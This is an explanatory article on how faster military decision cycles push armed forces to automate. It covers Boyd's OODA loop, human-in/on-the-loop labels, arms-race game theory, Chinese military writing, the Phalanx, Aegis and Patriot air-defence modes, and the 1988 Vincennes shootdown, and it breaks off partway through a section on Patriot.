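# Military decision speed and human control: how faster opponents push armed forces to automate

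## What is a decision cycle, and where do people sit in it?

A decision cycle is the repeated sequence of sensing a situation, deciding what to do, acting, and sensing the result. A driver who sees brake lights ahead, judges the gap, presses the pedal and looks again completes one in a couple of seconds. A warship's crew goes through one when a new contact appears on the radar. An army headquarters may need a day or more to read its reports, settle on a plan and issue orders. Armed forces try to complete the cycle sooner than their opponents, and computers can now carry out some of its steps in a fraction of a second. This has made speed, a long-standing military interest, into a problem of control, because a person who has to read, think and press a button may be the slowest part of the cycle.

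Much military writing on decision cycles takes its vocabulary from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a Pentagon consultant after retiring in 1975. Boyd split the cycle into four steps (observe, orient, decide and act), and it is called the OODA loop after their initials. He published almost nothing. He spread his ideas through slide briefings to officers, politicians and journalists, which he kept rewriting for the rest of his life.

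### The four steps, and the arrows between them

Observing means taking in information. According to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, Brown and Osinga's (2025) edition of Boyd's recorded talks, this includes new reports from outside, changes in the surroundings, and feedback from the observer's own earlier decisions and actions.

Orienting means making sense of what has been observed. Boyd (2018), in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous printing of slides from 1987, defines orientation as the images, views or impressions of the world produced by a person's heritage, culture, past experience and present circumstances. Two radar operators can therefore interpret the same climbing dot differently. One who has spent years watching airliners will take it for an airliner, while one who heard an attack warning that morning may not. Boyd thought orientation the most important of the four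 steps because it governs how people observe, decide and act.

Deciding means choosing a course of action, and acting means carrying it out. In his last diagram of the loop, Boyd wrote "hypothesis" beside the decision and "test" beside the action. A captain who turns the ship away from a suspicious boat is in effect testing whether the boat is harmless, on the assumption that a harmless boat will not follow. The captain's next look at the boat shows whether it followed.

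Textbooks often draw this process as a circle of four arrows. Grant Hammond, who edited the 1987 slides, complains in an appendix that Boyd never drew such a circle and that it grossly oversimplifies the idea. But Boyd was partly responsible. An associate who worked with him on the diagram writes in Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* that Boyd was still describing a plain sequence of observe, orient, decide and act in 1989. He found the circle inadequate only when he needed a sketch for his final briefing, which he finished in June 1995 after many drafts.

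The finished diagram has several arrows that the circle lacks. Results flow back to observation from the decision as well as from the action, so a commander can start correcting a plan before anyone has carried it out. Another arrow runs back from orientation to observation, because what people already believe affects where they look. Another runs from orientation straight to action, skipping the decision, as when a pilot turns hard at the first sight of a missile's smoke trail without weighing any options. Boyd called this "implicit guidance and control". Brown and Osinga explain it as habit built up over years of practice, like the habits that let members of a sports team or a family act together without discussion.

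That shortcut complicates any argument about human control. A person can occupy the decision step without deliberating if training has taught them to press a certain button when they see a certain picture on the screen. Much of what shapes the decision therefore happens long before the crisis. Brown and Osinga remark that once events begin, it is too late to wish you had slept better or read the right book.

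### What Boyd meant by getting inside an opponent's loop

The loop first reached a wide audience in Boyd's 1976 briefing "Patterns of Conflict", which opens with air-to-air combat. Boyd wanted a fighter that could lose and gain energy faster than its opponent while turning more tightly, and he called such abrupt changes "fast transients". In his example, the buttonhook turn, the aircraft in front suddenly brakes and turns, and the attacker overshoots because it is still flying towards where the other aircraft would have been.

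When the army historian Roger Spiller criticised "Patterns of Conflict" in the early 1980s, Boyd wrote in the margin that the loop came out of anomalies in the development and flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17, two prototypes that competed for an Air Force contract in 1974. Brown and Osinga reproduce the note. Boyd denied the popular story that he derived the loop from the Korean War, where American F-86 fighters beat the Soviet-built MiG-15. His slides still used Korea as an illustration, along with the German defeat of France in 1940 and the Israeli hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976. In an earlier briefing, quoted in Slightly East of New (2010), Boyd described what he saw in common among the cases: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives."

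Boyd generalised from dogfights to war as a whole, advising forces to operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, "better yet", to get inside the adversary's loop. Getting inside the loop means changing the situation before the adversary can respond to it. Suppose one side needs ten seconds to complete its loop and the other needs thirty. By the time the slower side acts on what it saw, the faster side has changed the situation three times, so the slower side is responding to a situation that no longer exists. If this continues, the slower side's understanding of events becomes less and less accurate. Boyd expected that side to over-react to some things, under-react to others, and finally collapse into confusion.

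Since only the difference between the two cycles counts here, there are two ways to widen it, and Boyd recommended both at once: "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time". Better sensors and quicker weapons do the compressing. Clouding or distorting what the adversary observes, and hindering what he tries to do, does the stretching. (Speed was only one ingredient for Boyd, who put variety, harmony and initiative beside it, and critics doubt that real armies move in loops at all.)

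Officers today would say the stretching happens in a contested environment, where an opponent jams, deceives or attacks the sensors, links and forces one relies on. A drone that sends back clear video and obeys at once over an empty test range may lose its satellite positioning, receive a false position or drop out of radio contact over a front line because the opponent is interfering with it. Its operator then has to observe with missing or false information.

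The kill chain is narrower than the OODA loop. It covers the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. American forces usually list six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means noticing that something is there, fixing means establishing exactly where, and tracking means following it as it moves. Targeting means choosing a weapon and getting permission to use it. After the engagement, someone has to check whether the strike worked, which returns the chain to observation. A single kill chain may contain many turns of the OODA loop, as when a crew loses a moving vehicle behind a hill and has to work out where it will reappear. An opponent who breaks any one link, for instance by jamming the radio that carries the permission, may save the target.

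### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Debates about automation in war generally sort systems by where the person stands in relation to the loop.

A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves. A banking app that holds a transfer until the customer taps "confirm" works this way, and so does an armed drone that cannot launch a missile until its operator releases it.

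A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Adaptive cruise control, for example, brakes and accelerates by itself until the driver touches the brake. Some warships carry a radar-directed gun that, in automatic mode, can fire on incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to stop it.

A human is out of the loop when the system acts with no person able to intervene in time. An airbag, for example, inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, before the driver can react. A military example is the magnetic sea mine, which navies laid in large numbers in the Second World War and which explodes when it senses a steel hull, with nobody watching. People still decided where to lay the mine, what kind of signal should set it off and how long it should stay live. This is called advance delegation, in which people set beforehand the rules,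 areas, target types and time limits within which a machine may act. US policy uses a different criterion. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator, whether or not anyone is watching.

The three labels are useful but too coarse for how much people rely on them, partly because they leave out how much time the human has. A supervisor who needs five seconds to understand what is happening cannot stop an engagement that is over in three, so a system can have a human on the loop according to its manual and out of the loop in practice, even if nobody changes a setting. Similarly, an officer who must approve an engagement counts as in the loop whether they have ten minutes and the raw sensor data or ten seconds and a red symbol.

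The labels also describe only the end of the cycle, when somebody fires or holds fire. They don't cover who found the target, sorted it from a hundred other objects and concluded that it was hostile. Machines increasingly do that earlier work. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) goes through the OODA loop to show where militaries use decision-support systems, which gather data and propose assessments, targets or plans for a person to decide on. These systems help people observe and orient by sifting raw intelligence and assembling it into one picture, and help them decide by generating and ranking possible courses of action. One of the paper's examples is MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir. By the company's account, it draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social-media posts, uses image-recognition models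 to pick out and follow vehicles and structures, and alerts users when conditions they have set are met.

A commander who works from such a picture and personally approves every strike is in the loop by any definition. But the machine did much of the observing and a fair part of the orienting, and if Boyd was right, much of the outcome depends on orientation. Wood and colleagues say that the way a system frames the options may undermine the user's judgement of them.

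### Rating each step separately

Research on how people work with machines offers a better framework. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model is meant to give them an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. This choice matters because automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work.

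A ten-point scale, which goes back to Sheridan's earlier work with William Verplank, describes how far a computer automates the choice of action. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at 3 a short list, and at 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. From 7 upwards it acts first. It always reports afterwards at 7, reports on request at 8, reports only when its own rules require it at 9, and leaves the person out entirely at 10. On this scale, "in the loop" covers roughly levels 1 to 5, "on the loop" is level 6, and "out of the loop" covers levels 7 to 10. The three labels therefore group together different levels of automation, and they do so for only one of the four functions.

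The four functions correspond to Boyd's steps. Gathering information is observing, analysing it is orienting, choosing an action is deciding, and carrying it out is acting. The match is weakest for orienting. To an engineer, analysis means tasks such as combining two sensor readings or predicting where an aircraft will be in a minute, whereas Boyd's orientation includes a person's whole background. A machine also has a background of a kind, in the examples its developers trained it on and the rules they wrote, but the crew using it may know little about either.

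The four settings also affect one another, which is why Boyd's extra arrows matter. Software that highlights some contacts on a screen and leaves the others visible helps a person observe, but software that removes the others has already done part of the orienting. Whoever makes the decision then cannot choose to look at the removed contacts.

### One radar contact, three divisions of labour

A ship's radar might pick up an unknown aircraft 60 kilometres away, flying straight towards the ship at 250 metres a second. The aircraft would arrive in four minutes. It could be an airliner off its route, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder (the device that answers an electronic request for identity), or an attacker.

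In the first arrangement, the crew identifies the contact and decides whether to fire. The radar finds and follows the contact automatically, as radars have done for decades. An operator queries the transponder, checks the airline routes and calls the aircraft by radio, and the officers argue over what the answers mean. The captain then decides without a recommendation from the computer. If the captain orders the crew to fire, the missile guides itself, with some help from the ship, because nobody can steer one by hand.

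If the software identifies the contact instead, the crew only approves. The software combines the radar data with the transponder reply and the route, marks the contact as probably hostile, moves it to the top of the list and recommends a weapon, which fires only when the captain presses the button.

A third ship divides the work the other way round. Its crew identifies contacts by hand, as the first crew did. But once an officer marks a contact as hostile, the machine chooses the weapon and when to fire, and it fires unless someone stops it within fifteen seconds.

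| Division of labour | Observe: machine's share | Orient: machine's share | Decide: machine's share | Act: machine's share | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew identifies and decides | Medium | Low | Low (level 1) | High | In the loop |
| Software identifies, crew approves | High | High | Medium (level 5) | High | In the loop |
| Crew identifies, machine fires unless vetoed | Medium | Low | High (level 6) | High | On the loop |

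Each row of the table shows how much people do at each of the four steps, but the usual label covers only one step. The first two ships share a label although their officers do very different work. The usual ranking gives a human in the loop more control than a human on the loop, which looks doubtful for the other two ships because the hard part of dealing with an unknown contact is identifying it. The crew that holds only a veto has identified the contact itself, while the captain who holds the approval button has relied on a computer to identify it.

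The software might attach a different aircraft's transponder reply to this contact. The approving captain sees a symbol and a recommendation, and would have to open the underlying data to find the mistake. Officers who handle the clues themselves are more likely to notice that two clues conflict, although tired officers also misidentify contacts, and software might catch some of those mistakes.

On the third ship, marking a contact as hostile arguably gives permission to fire, which would put the crew in the loop. That reading is reasonable, and one reason to prefer the profile is that it avoids this dispute over the label.

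A ship can also move between rows of the table. The captain may leave every judgement to the crew on a quiet patrol, switch on the software's identification when traffic increases, and allow automatic fire against anything fast and low once an attack has begun. This is called variable human involvement, which means that the degree of human control differs by process and changes with time, threat and communications. The pressure to automate can build quickly. If forty unknown aircraft appear together instead of one, an officer who wants to identify each by hand before they arrive has six seconds for each.

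## How does a faster opponent push a defender to automate?

An officer with six seconds for each contact has an obvious reason to hand the job to a machine. Some writers on defence turn that reason into a general argument about opponents who act at machine speed. An opinion essay that The Cipher Brief, an American national-security outlet, published in 2026 gives a clear version of it. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

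1. In some kinds of fighting, the side with the much slower decision cycle loses.
2. A cycle in which a person makes the decision runs at human speed, however quickly machines handle the other steps.
3. The opponent is willing to let machines run the whole cycle.
4. Losing would be worse than the mistakes an unsupervised machine would make, and the defender has no other way to close the gap.
5. So in those kinds of fighting, the defender has to let machines decide too.

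The author makes the first three claims openly, but the conclusion also needs the fourth, for which the essay gives little support. The author warns that full human control against a machine-speed adversary guarantees defeat, and that full autonomy without adequate trust risks catastrophic errors. Without some estimate of how likely each outcome is, a reader can't tell which danger is greater. The author still thinks people should keep most decisions in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel, and treats network defence as an easier case for automation than lethal force.

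The essay's claim about the opponent is also weaker than it first looks. Near the start, the problem arises only if opponents "are willing to close the loop entirely", but the last line drops that condition: "The adversaries are not waiting for us to decide." The essay doesn't show that any particular armed force has removed people from its decisions.

### Too little time, too many decisions, or no link

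"Speed" in these discussions tends to cover three different pressures. A single decision may have to come sooner than a person can make it. There may be enough time for each decision, but too many decisions for the people on duty. Or a person may have the time and attention to decide, but no working connection to the weapon.

Cheap drones have made the number of decisions a defender faces a pressing problem. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes so many drones on Ukraine's front line that they change what any person can perceive, decide and authorise in time. Attackers are working to increase the numbers further. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones, according to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research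 organisation RAND. A defender can add staff, but only up to a point. Brookings' *Applying arms control frameworks to autonomous weapons* notes that armed forces already struggle to find enough drone pilots, that overwork burns pilots out, and that nobody could control 10,000 drones without help from AI. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, expects overloaded people to relieve bottlenecks by bundling decisions together. If an officer approves twenty targets with one click, the degree of human control has changed even though the rules are the same.

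Armed forces may also automate because communication links fail, a problem that faster decisions don't solve. The remote operators of an uncrewed submarine may have hours to consider a target but no way to send their decision. Defense One (2015) listed poor radio links as a motive for autonomous weapons, separate from the need for speed. Better radios may help, and so may instructing the submarine to turn back when it loses contact. If neither is good enough, the remaining option is to delegate the decision to the machine in advance.

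### How many seconds does the officer get?

The time pressure is easiest to see with numbers. The speeds and delays below are illustrative assumptions, but the geometry is real. Radar waves travel almost straight, so the curve of the Earth hides a missile that flies low over the sea until it is fairly close. A rule of thumb gives the distance in kilometres at which it appears, with both heights in metres:

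detection range = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 20 metres above the water therefore first sees a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.6 kilometres away. Suppose the crew wants to destroy it at least 5 kilometres from the ship. An interceptor that flies 1 kilometre a second needs 5 seconds to get there. Tracking the missile and launching the interceptor take another 10 seconds between them. With distances in kilometres and the missile's speed in kilometres a second, this leaves:

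seconds for the decision = (27.6 − 5) ÷ missile speed − 5 − 10

A missile travelling just below the speed of sound, at 290 metres a second, takes 78 seconds to reach the 5-kilometre line, so the officer has about 63 seconds. A missile travelling at two and a half times the speed of sound, 850 metres a second, takes 27 seconds, so the officer has about 12. If a review takes 10 seconds, a careful officer has time to review either missile, but almost no time for a second look at the faster one.

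An officer needs 80 seconds to review eight missiles arriving together, which is more time than is available in either case. Against the slower missiles, the officer can review six of the eight, and a second officer would make it possible to review them all, since each would need only 40 seconds. Against the faster missiles, the ship would need eight officers working in parallel. The alternative is to review the whole group at once, which fits into 12 seconds but makes it easier to miss a contact that doesn't belong.

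Defense One reported that by 2015 such pressures had led at least 30 countries to field defensive systems that can fire on their own under human supervision.

The missile covers 850 metres a second whether a person or software launched it, so a ship's crew may need automatic defences even against an opponent who puts a person in charge of every launch. The argument's claim about the opponent's willingness to automate is unnecessary in this case, but it matters when the two sides react to each other repeatedly, as in fights between drones or between intruders and defenders on a network.

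### The race as a two-player game

In those contests, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep human approval in a certain class of weapons or automate those weapons. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for A, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), under two assumptions about what A wants. B's ranking is the same with the roles swapped.

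| Outcome | A's rank in a prisoner's dilemma | A's rank in a coordination problem |
|---|---|---|
| A automates, B keeps approval | 4 | 3 |
| Both keep approval | 3 | 4 |
| Both automate | 2 | 2 |
| A keeps approval, B automates | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in their top two places, but this changes the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by automating if B keeps approval (4 rather than 3) and also if B automates (2 rather than 1). B reasons the same way, so both automate and get their third choice, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. They would need inspections and penalties that make cheating unattractive, because each side gains by breaking a promise.

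In the coordination problem, which game theorists call a stag hunt, A prefers to keep approval as long as B does. If both sides keep it, neither has a reason to change. The same is true if both automate, because neither wants to be the only slow side. If the ranks are treated as amounts, A should keep approval when it thinks the chance that B will do so is above one half. If being the only slow side would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, the chance has to be above seven in eight, so two governments that both want human approval could both give it up over a fairly small doubt about each other.

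Assurance can solve this second problem, because each side only has to convince the other of something true. The United States and China attempted this in 2024 with a joint statement that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons (Keating 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). According to *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, binding commitments between the two countries on other military uses of AI are unlikely, but talks could produce minimum technical standards.

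Writers often call the race a prisoner's dilemma without checking which outcome each side ranks first. Modern Diplomacy's *The Prisoner's Dilemma of AI Militarism* (2025) uses the label because every state would gain from limits but "no one trusts the others to do so first". That lack of trust is just as much a feature of the stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing language models, does specify the ranking. In its scenario about autonomous strike drones, a defence minister's best outcome is to press ahead while the rival holds back, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. The same benchmark classes the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But its designers chose these payoffs, so they are not evidence of what real defence ministries want.

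Which game a real case resembles depends on whether a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still automate. The advantage in speed is a reason to do so. But the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* points out that fast autonomous weapons could also kill their own side's troops faster than anyone could intervene, which gives armed forces a selfish reason to keep people as a fail-safe. The answer probably differs by weapon. A state would seem to gain little from being alone in automating nuclear launch, but a fleet of fighter drones that needs no human approval might well beat one that does.

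Even a country that truthfully says it requires human approval before its weapons fire will find this difficult to prove. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the approval requirement may be a software setting that a crew can change in a minute.

### What Chinese military writers say about machine speed

American writers who worry about a machine-speed opponent often have China in mind. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) reviewed Chinese plans, articles and patents on AI in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA expects a shift to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI will be as integral as information technology is now. Some of its thinkers go further and anticipate a battlefield "singularity", when the human mind can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and nuclear risk, also mentions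 this idea and argues that machines' reaction times would give them an edge over forces under human control.

The "singularity" these thinkers describe is less drastic than the word suggests, because commanders would move from in the loop to on the loop, keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each combat decision. Kania found PLA writers who openly discussed removing people altogether, which the official American position did not contemplate. But there was no consensus among them, and Kania thought an early move to full autonomy unlikely. The PLA's habit of concentrating authority at the top could encourage or discourage automation. Leaders who distrust their subordinates may welcome software that bypasses them, or they may be just as unwilling to delegate to software. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement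 over delegation, in which PLA researchers want to give subordinate commanders more freedom to cope with the demands of future war, while Beijing prefers centralised political control.

Later surveys found a similar mixture. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (CNA, 2021) examined 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020. The writers expected AI to speed up the whole OODA loop, and some thought this would favour whoever moved first, but most still kept people in command at the strategic level. Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022) describes a debate whose participants assume that officers and AI will decide together, each making up for the other's weaknesses.

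In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 by the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's top military body. Many recommended AI as a way to speed up commanders' decisions. In one line of thought, AI would come to dominate battlefield decisions in the last of three phases. Yet many articles also expressed concern that machines would get out of control, or that operations would move faster than political leaders could follow and turn a crisis into a war. Some called for a human in the loop.

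The best support for the argument from speed comes from Wang and colleagues, who reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Two writers from an air-defence brigade imagine software that receives a live list of targets, compares the available weapons, assigns the strikes and ends by "autonomously closing the kill chain". Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or uncontrolled AI, whereas Takagi found a good deal, which may be because they read different material. Much of the RAND sample is technical research on subjects such as target tracking and drone formations, which gives authors little reason to discuss how wars start. Wang and colleagues also caution that journal articles may not reflect what PLA units do.

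The Chinese military's official insistence on human control has grown along with its enthusiasm for AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles by keyword. The number that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share insisting on human control grew only from about 5 to 6 per cent. The usual reason given is that a machine cannot bear responsibility for war. Lim notes that the military leadership controls the newspaper, so its articles are evidence of the position the institution endorses, not of what its officers believe.

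China's diplomatic position is similarly open to interpretation. The government has repeatedly supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) shows that it defines these weapons narrowly. A military could therefore comply with such a ban and still automate a great deal.

Lim also identifies a pressure to automate that is unrelated to speed. By January 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, had removed five of the six officers he appointed to the top military commission in 2022. Other researchers conclude from procurement records that the leadership may use AI to make up for an officer corps it considers weak. If so, China might automate more of its command even against a slow opponent.

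These writings show that the PLA wants faster kill chains and expects machines to carry out more of each one. It is still unclear whether the PLA will do without human approval, and that can only be judged from the weapons it fields and how its units use them.

Each side's fears also increase the other's. Kania found that Chinese thinking on AI drew heavily on American plans, and the Hoover Institution judges that those plans intensified China's own efforts. According to a CSET study, Chinese experts tend to overestimate American military AI and worry that it will leave China less time to respond to an attack, which mirrors the American argument. In the stag hunt, overestimating the rival's machines could be enough to push both players to automate.

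### When time is not the limit, or the defender can get more of it

Other steps often take longer than human approval. If an aircraft needs 40 minutes to reach its target and an officer takes two minutes to approve the strike before take-off, removing the officer shortens the process by less than 5 per cent. If the officer decides while the aircraft is on its way, removing the officer saves no time. Faster decisions also help little when an army is waiting for fuel. Wang and colleagues cite Chinese PLA logistics researchers who regard the speed of supply as a critical bottleneck for rapid strikes.

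Even when approval is the slow step, the defender can look for time elsewhere. The table lists several options for the ship in the earlier calculation and the seconds each leaves for a human decision. The last row is for a case in which a radar aircraft detects the missile from 100 kilometres away and passes its position to the ship.

| Change to the ship's defence | Missile at 290 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s | Time for eight 10-second reviews? |
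|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 s | 12 s | No |
| Tracking and launch take 4 s instead of 10 s | 69 s | 18 s | No |
| Radar at 40 m instead of 20 m | 89 s | 21 s | Only for the slower missiles |
| Radar aircraft detects at 100 km | 313 s | 97 s | Yes |

Faster tracking and launching is a kind of automation, but it gives the officer 50% more time against the faster missile. Machines can speed up the steps around a decision so that a person can still make it. Earlier detection adds far more time. With a radar aircraft overhead, one officer could review all eight of the faster missiles in turn and have 17 seconds to spare. But the aircraft has to be in the air at the right moment, and the opponent may shoot it down first. An opponent can also send sixteen missiles instead of eight, which would take 160 seconds to review.

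Other measures limit the damage from a slow decision. A decoy draws some of the missiles towards empty sea. A headquarters in a hardened bunker may survive the first strike, which gives its staff time to find out what happened before they respond. An air force that spreads its aircraft over twenty airfields loses only a few of them if the defence of one airfield reacts too slowly. All of these measures are expensive, and a ship at sea can use only some of them. But they weaken the first step of the argument for automating, because a slow decision no longer has to mean a lost battle.

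The defender can also slow the opponent down, as Boyd recommended. Wang and colleagues name interference and deception as alternatives to speeding up the defender's own kill chain. RSIS's *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025) forecasts decision cycles far faster than humans can respond within two decades, but warns that decoys and false data could cause such systems to miscalculate and misfire.

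The argument from speed is strongest in the remaining cases, such as a fast missile that appears over the horizon without warning. Even then, people can decide beforehand when a weapon may fire automatically. *Meaningful human command* (2023) compares this advance delegation to the directives that patients write about their future medical care. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that human authority should shift with the tempo of events, the uncertainty and the risk of escalation. A captain who expects an attack might permit automatic fire for the next two hours, in one sector, against anything that flies below 30 metres and faster than 250 metres a second. Airliners don't deliberately fly that low and fast. A friendly jet might, but the captain has time to check where the friendly jets are before giving the order.

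## How much do people decide when a missile is seconds away?

Air-defence crews have worked under orders like that captain's for more than forty years. The Phalanx gun, the Aegis ship system and the Patriot battery entered American service between 1980 and 1984, and each can fire on a person's command or by itself. They are the oldest working example of weapons that allow different degrees of human involvement. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists all three among weapons that can select and engage targets on their own "under defined conditions". People set those conditions in advance, so how much they decide depends on how well they predicted what would come into range.

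### Who presses the button on Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

The Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles. It combines a radar and a 20-millimetre gun on one mount, and fires up to 75 rounds a second. In manual mode, the system tracks a target and recommends firing, and a sailor presses the button. In automatic mode, it also uses an object's speed and course to determine whether it threatens the ship, opens fire, and corrects its aim by tracking its own shells on radar. A sailor can order it to hold fire. But the gun is effective only to about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers in five seconds, so in practice the crew makes its decision when it switches the gun to automatic.

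A crew that sets a defensive gun to fire automatically may not foresee everything it will shoot at. In February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in an automatic mode and fired at the cloud, and a few of its rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody was hurt.

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and long-range missiles, so it often deals with targets that are still minutes away. Its crews can also be much more selective about what they automate. They write stored rules, called doctrine statements, that set what the system does when a contact fits a given description. The description can include speed, height, course, distance and the reply to an electronic identity check, and the action can range from alerting an officer to launching a missile. For example, a doctrine statement could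 be roughly equivalent to a captain's permission to fire at anything low and fast in one sector.

Aegis has four firing settings. In manual, people carry out each step of the engagement. In semi-automatic, the computer works out how to hit the target and a person fires. "Auto SM", named after the Standard Missile, automates more of the preparation but still needs a person to act before anything launches. In "Auto-Special", the ship fires at any contact that fits the statement unless someone stops it. A captain can have the statements written and tested before a patrol and leave them switched off until an attack looks likely. A separate key blocks every missile launch until someone turns it.

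*Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a U.S. Army field manual, describes the separate engagement and identification switches on Patriot, a truck-mounted system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In either engagement mode, the software ranks the most threatening targets in a "to-be-engaged queue". In semi-automatic mode, an operator works down the queue and presses a button for each target. In automatic mode, the system fires at queued targets by itself while the operators mostly watch, though they can override it. One of the two operators at the consoles starts and monitors engagements, and the other is there to make sure the battery doesn't fire at friendly aircraft.

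The identification switch may matter more than the engagement switch. When identification is on automatic, the software adds up points for and against each contact, using weights that the unit loads beforehand. It labels a contact a friend if it has enough positive points, hostile if it has enough negative points, and unknown if it falls in between. A contact that gives a valid coded reply to an electronic challenge is labelled a "true friend", a label that operators can revoke but cannot give. The Army preferred automatic identification because it expected the software to be faster, more reliable and more consistent than people. Even a crew that fires every shot itself can therefore be working from a list that software has sorted and labelled.

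Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Raytheon, which makes Patriot, calls the crew's power to override the automation "man-in-the-loop." That label is wrong in automatic mode, because a crew that can only override the system is "on the loop."

The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks its automatic mode gives operators too little control. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes the mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. By contrast, an Aegis captain can automate fire against one kind of target and keep the rest manual. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis as a case study of how an organisation's policies and procedures contribute to automation bias, the tendency to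 accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

### Hold, tight and free

A mode determines what the machine may do without a person. American and allied headquarters issue separate weapons control orders that determine which aircraft crews may shoot at. These orders apply in every mode.

| Order | Contact identified as hostile | Unidentified contact | Contact identified as friendly |
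|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire | May not fire |
| Weapons tight | May fire | May not fire | May not fire |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a direct order | Only in self-defence or on a direct order | May not fire |

Weapons tight and weapons free differ only in the middle column, but most of the danger is there. An airliner with a broken transponder is safe from a crew under weapons tight, which needs evidence that an aircraft is hostile before firing, but a crew under weapons free can fire unless it has evidence that the aircraft is friendly, which a broken transponder can't provide. A headquarters might order weapons free over empty sea during a heavy attack and weapons hold along the route its own bombers use to come home.

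Crews keep the right of self-defence under all three orders, so the identification software has more influence than the table suggests. If it labels a friendly jet as a missile heading for the battery, the crew may legally fire even under weapons hold.

### The airliner that seemed to dive

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

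A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the ship's recorded data to reconstruct those minutes. Shortly after take-off, an operator reported a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew on. Another sailor looked in the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The Americans radioed warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and got no answer.

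Then crew members began to call out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, but the recordings show an airliner climbing steadily at an ordinary speed. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, and the gunboats took up much of his attention in that time.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat. So the information was available, but a crew in full manual control of its weapons misread it.

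The ship's combat system was also partly to blame. The large screens in the command room did not show altitude, so to learn whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read numbers off a small display and compare them over time during a gun battle. *Machine Failing* (2024), which traces military accidents to flaws in how forces buy and develop software, includes the Vincennes among its four cases. Boyd's orientation step also helps explain the disaster, because once the crew had an F-14 in mind, they seem to have interpreted the numbers to match.

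### How Patriot crews came to trust the automatic mode

Patriot's designers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an early 1970s missile defence system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley thinks high automation was reasonable there, since nobody would have wanted to debate individual targets in a nuclear war. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft are common and targets are harder to classify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

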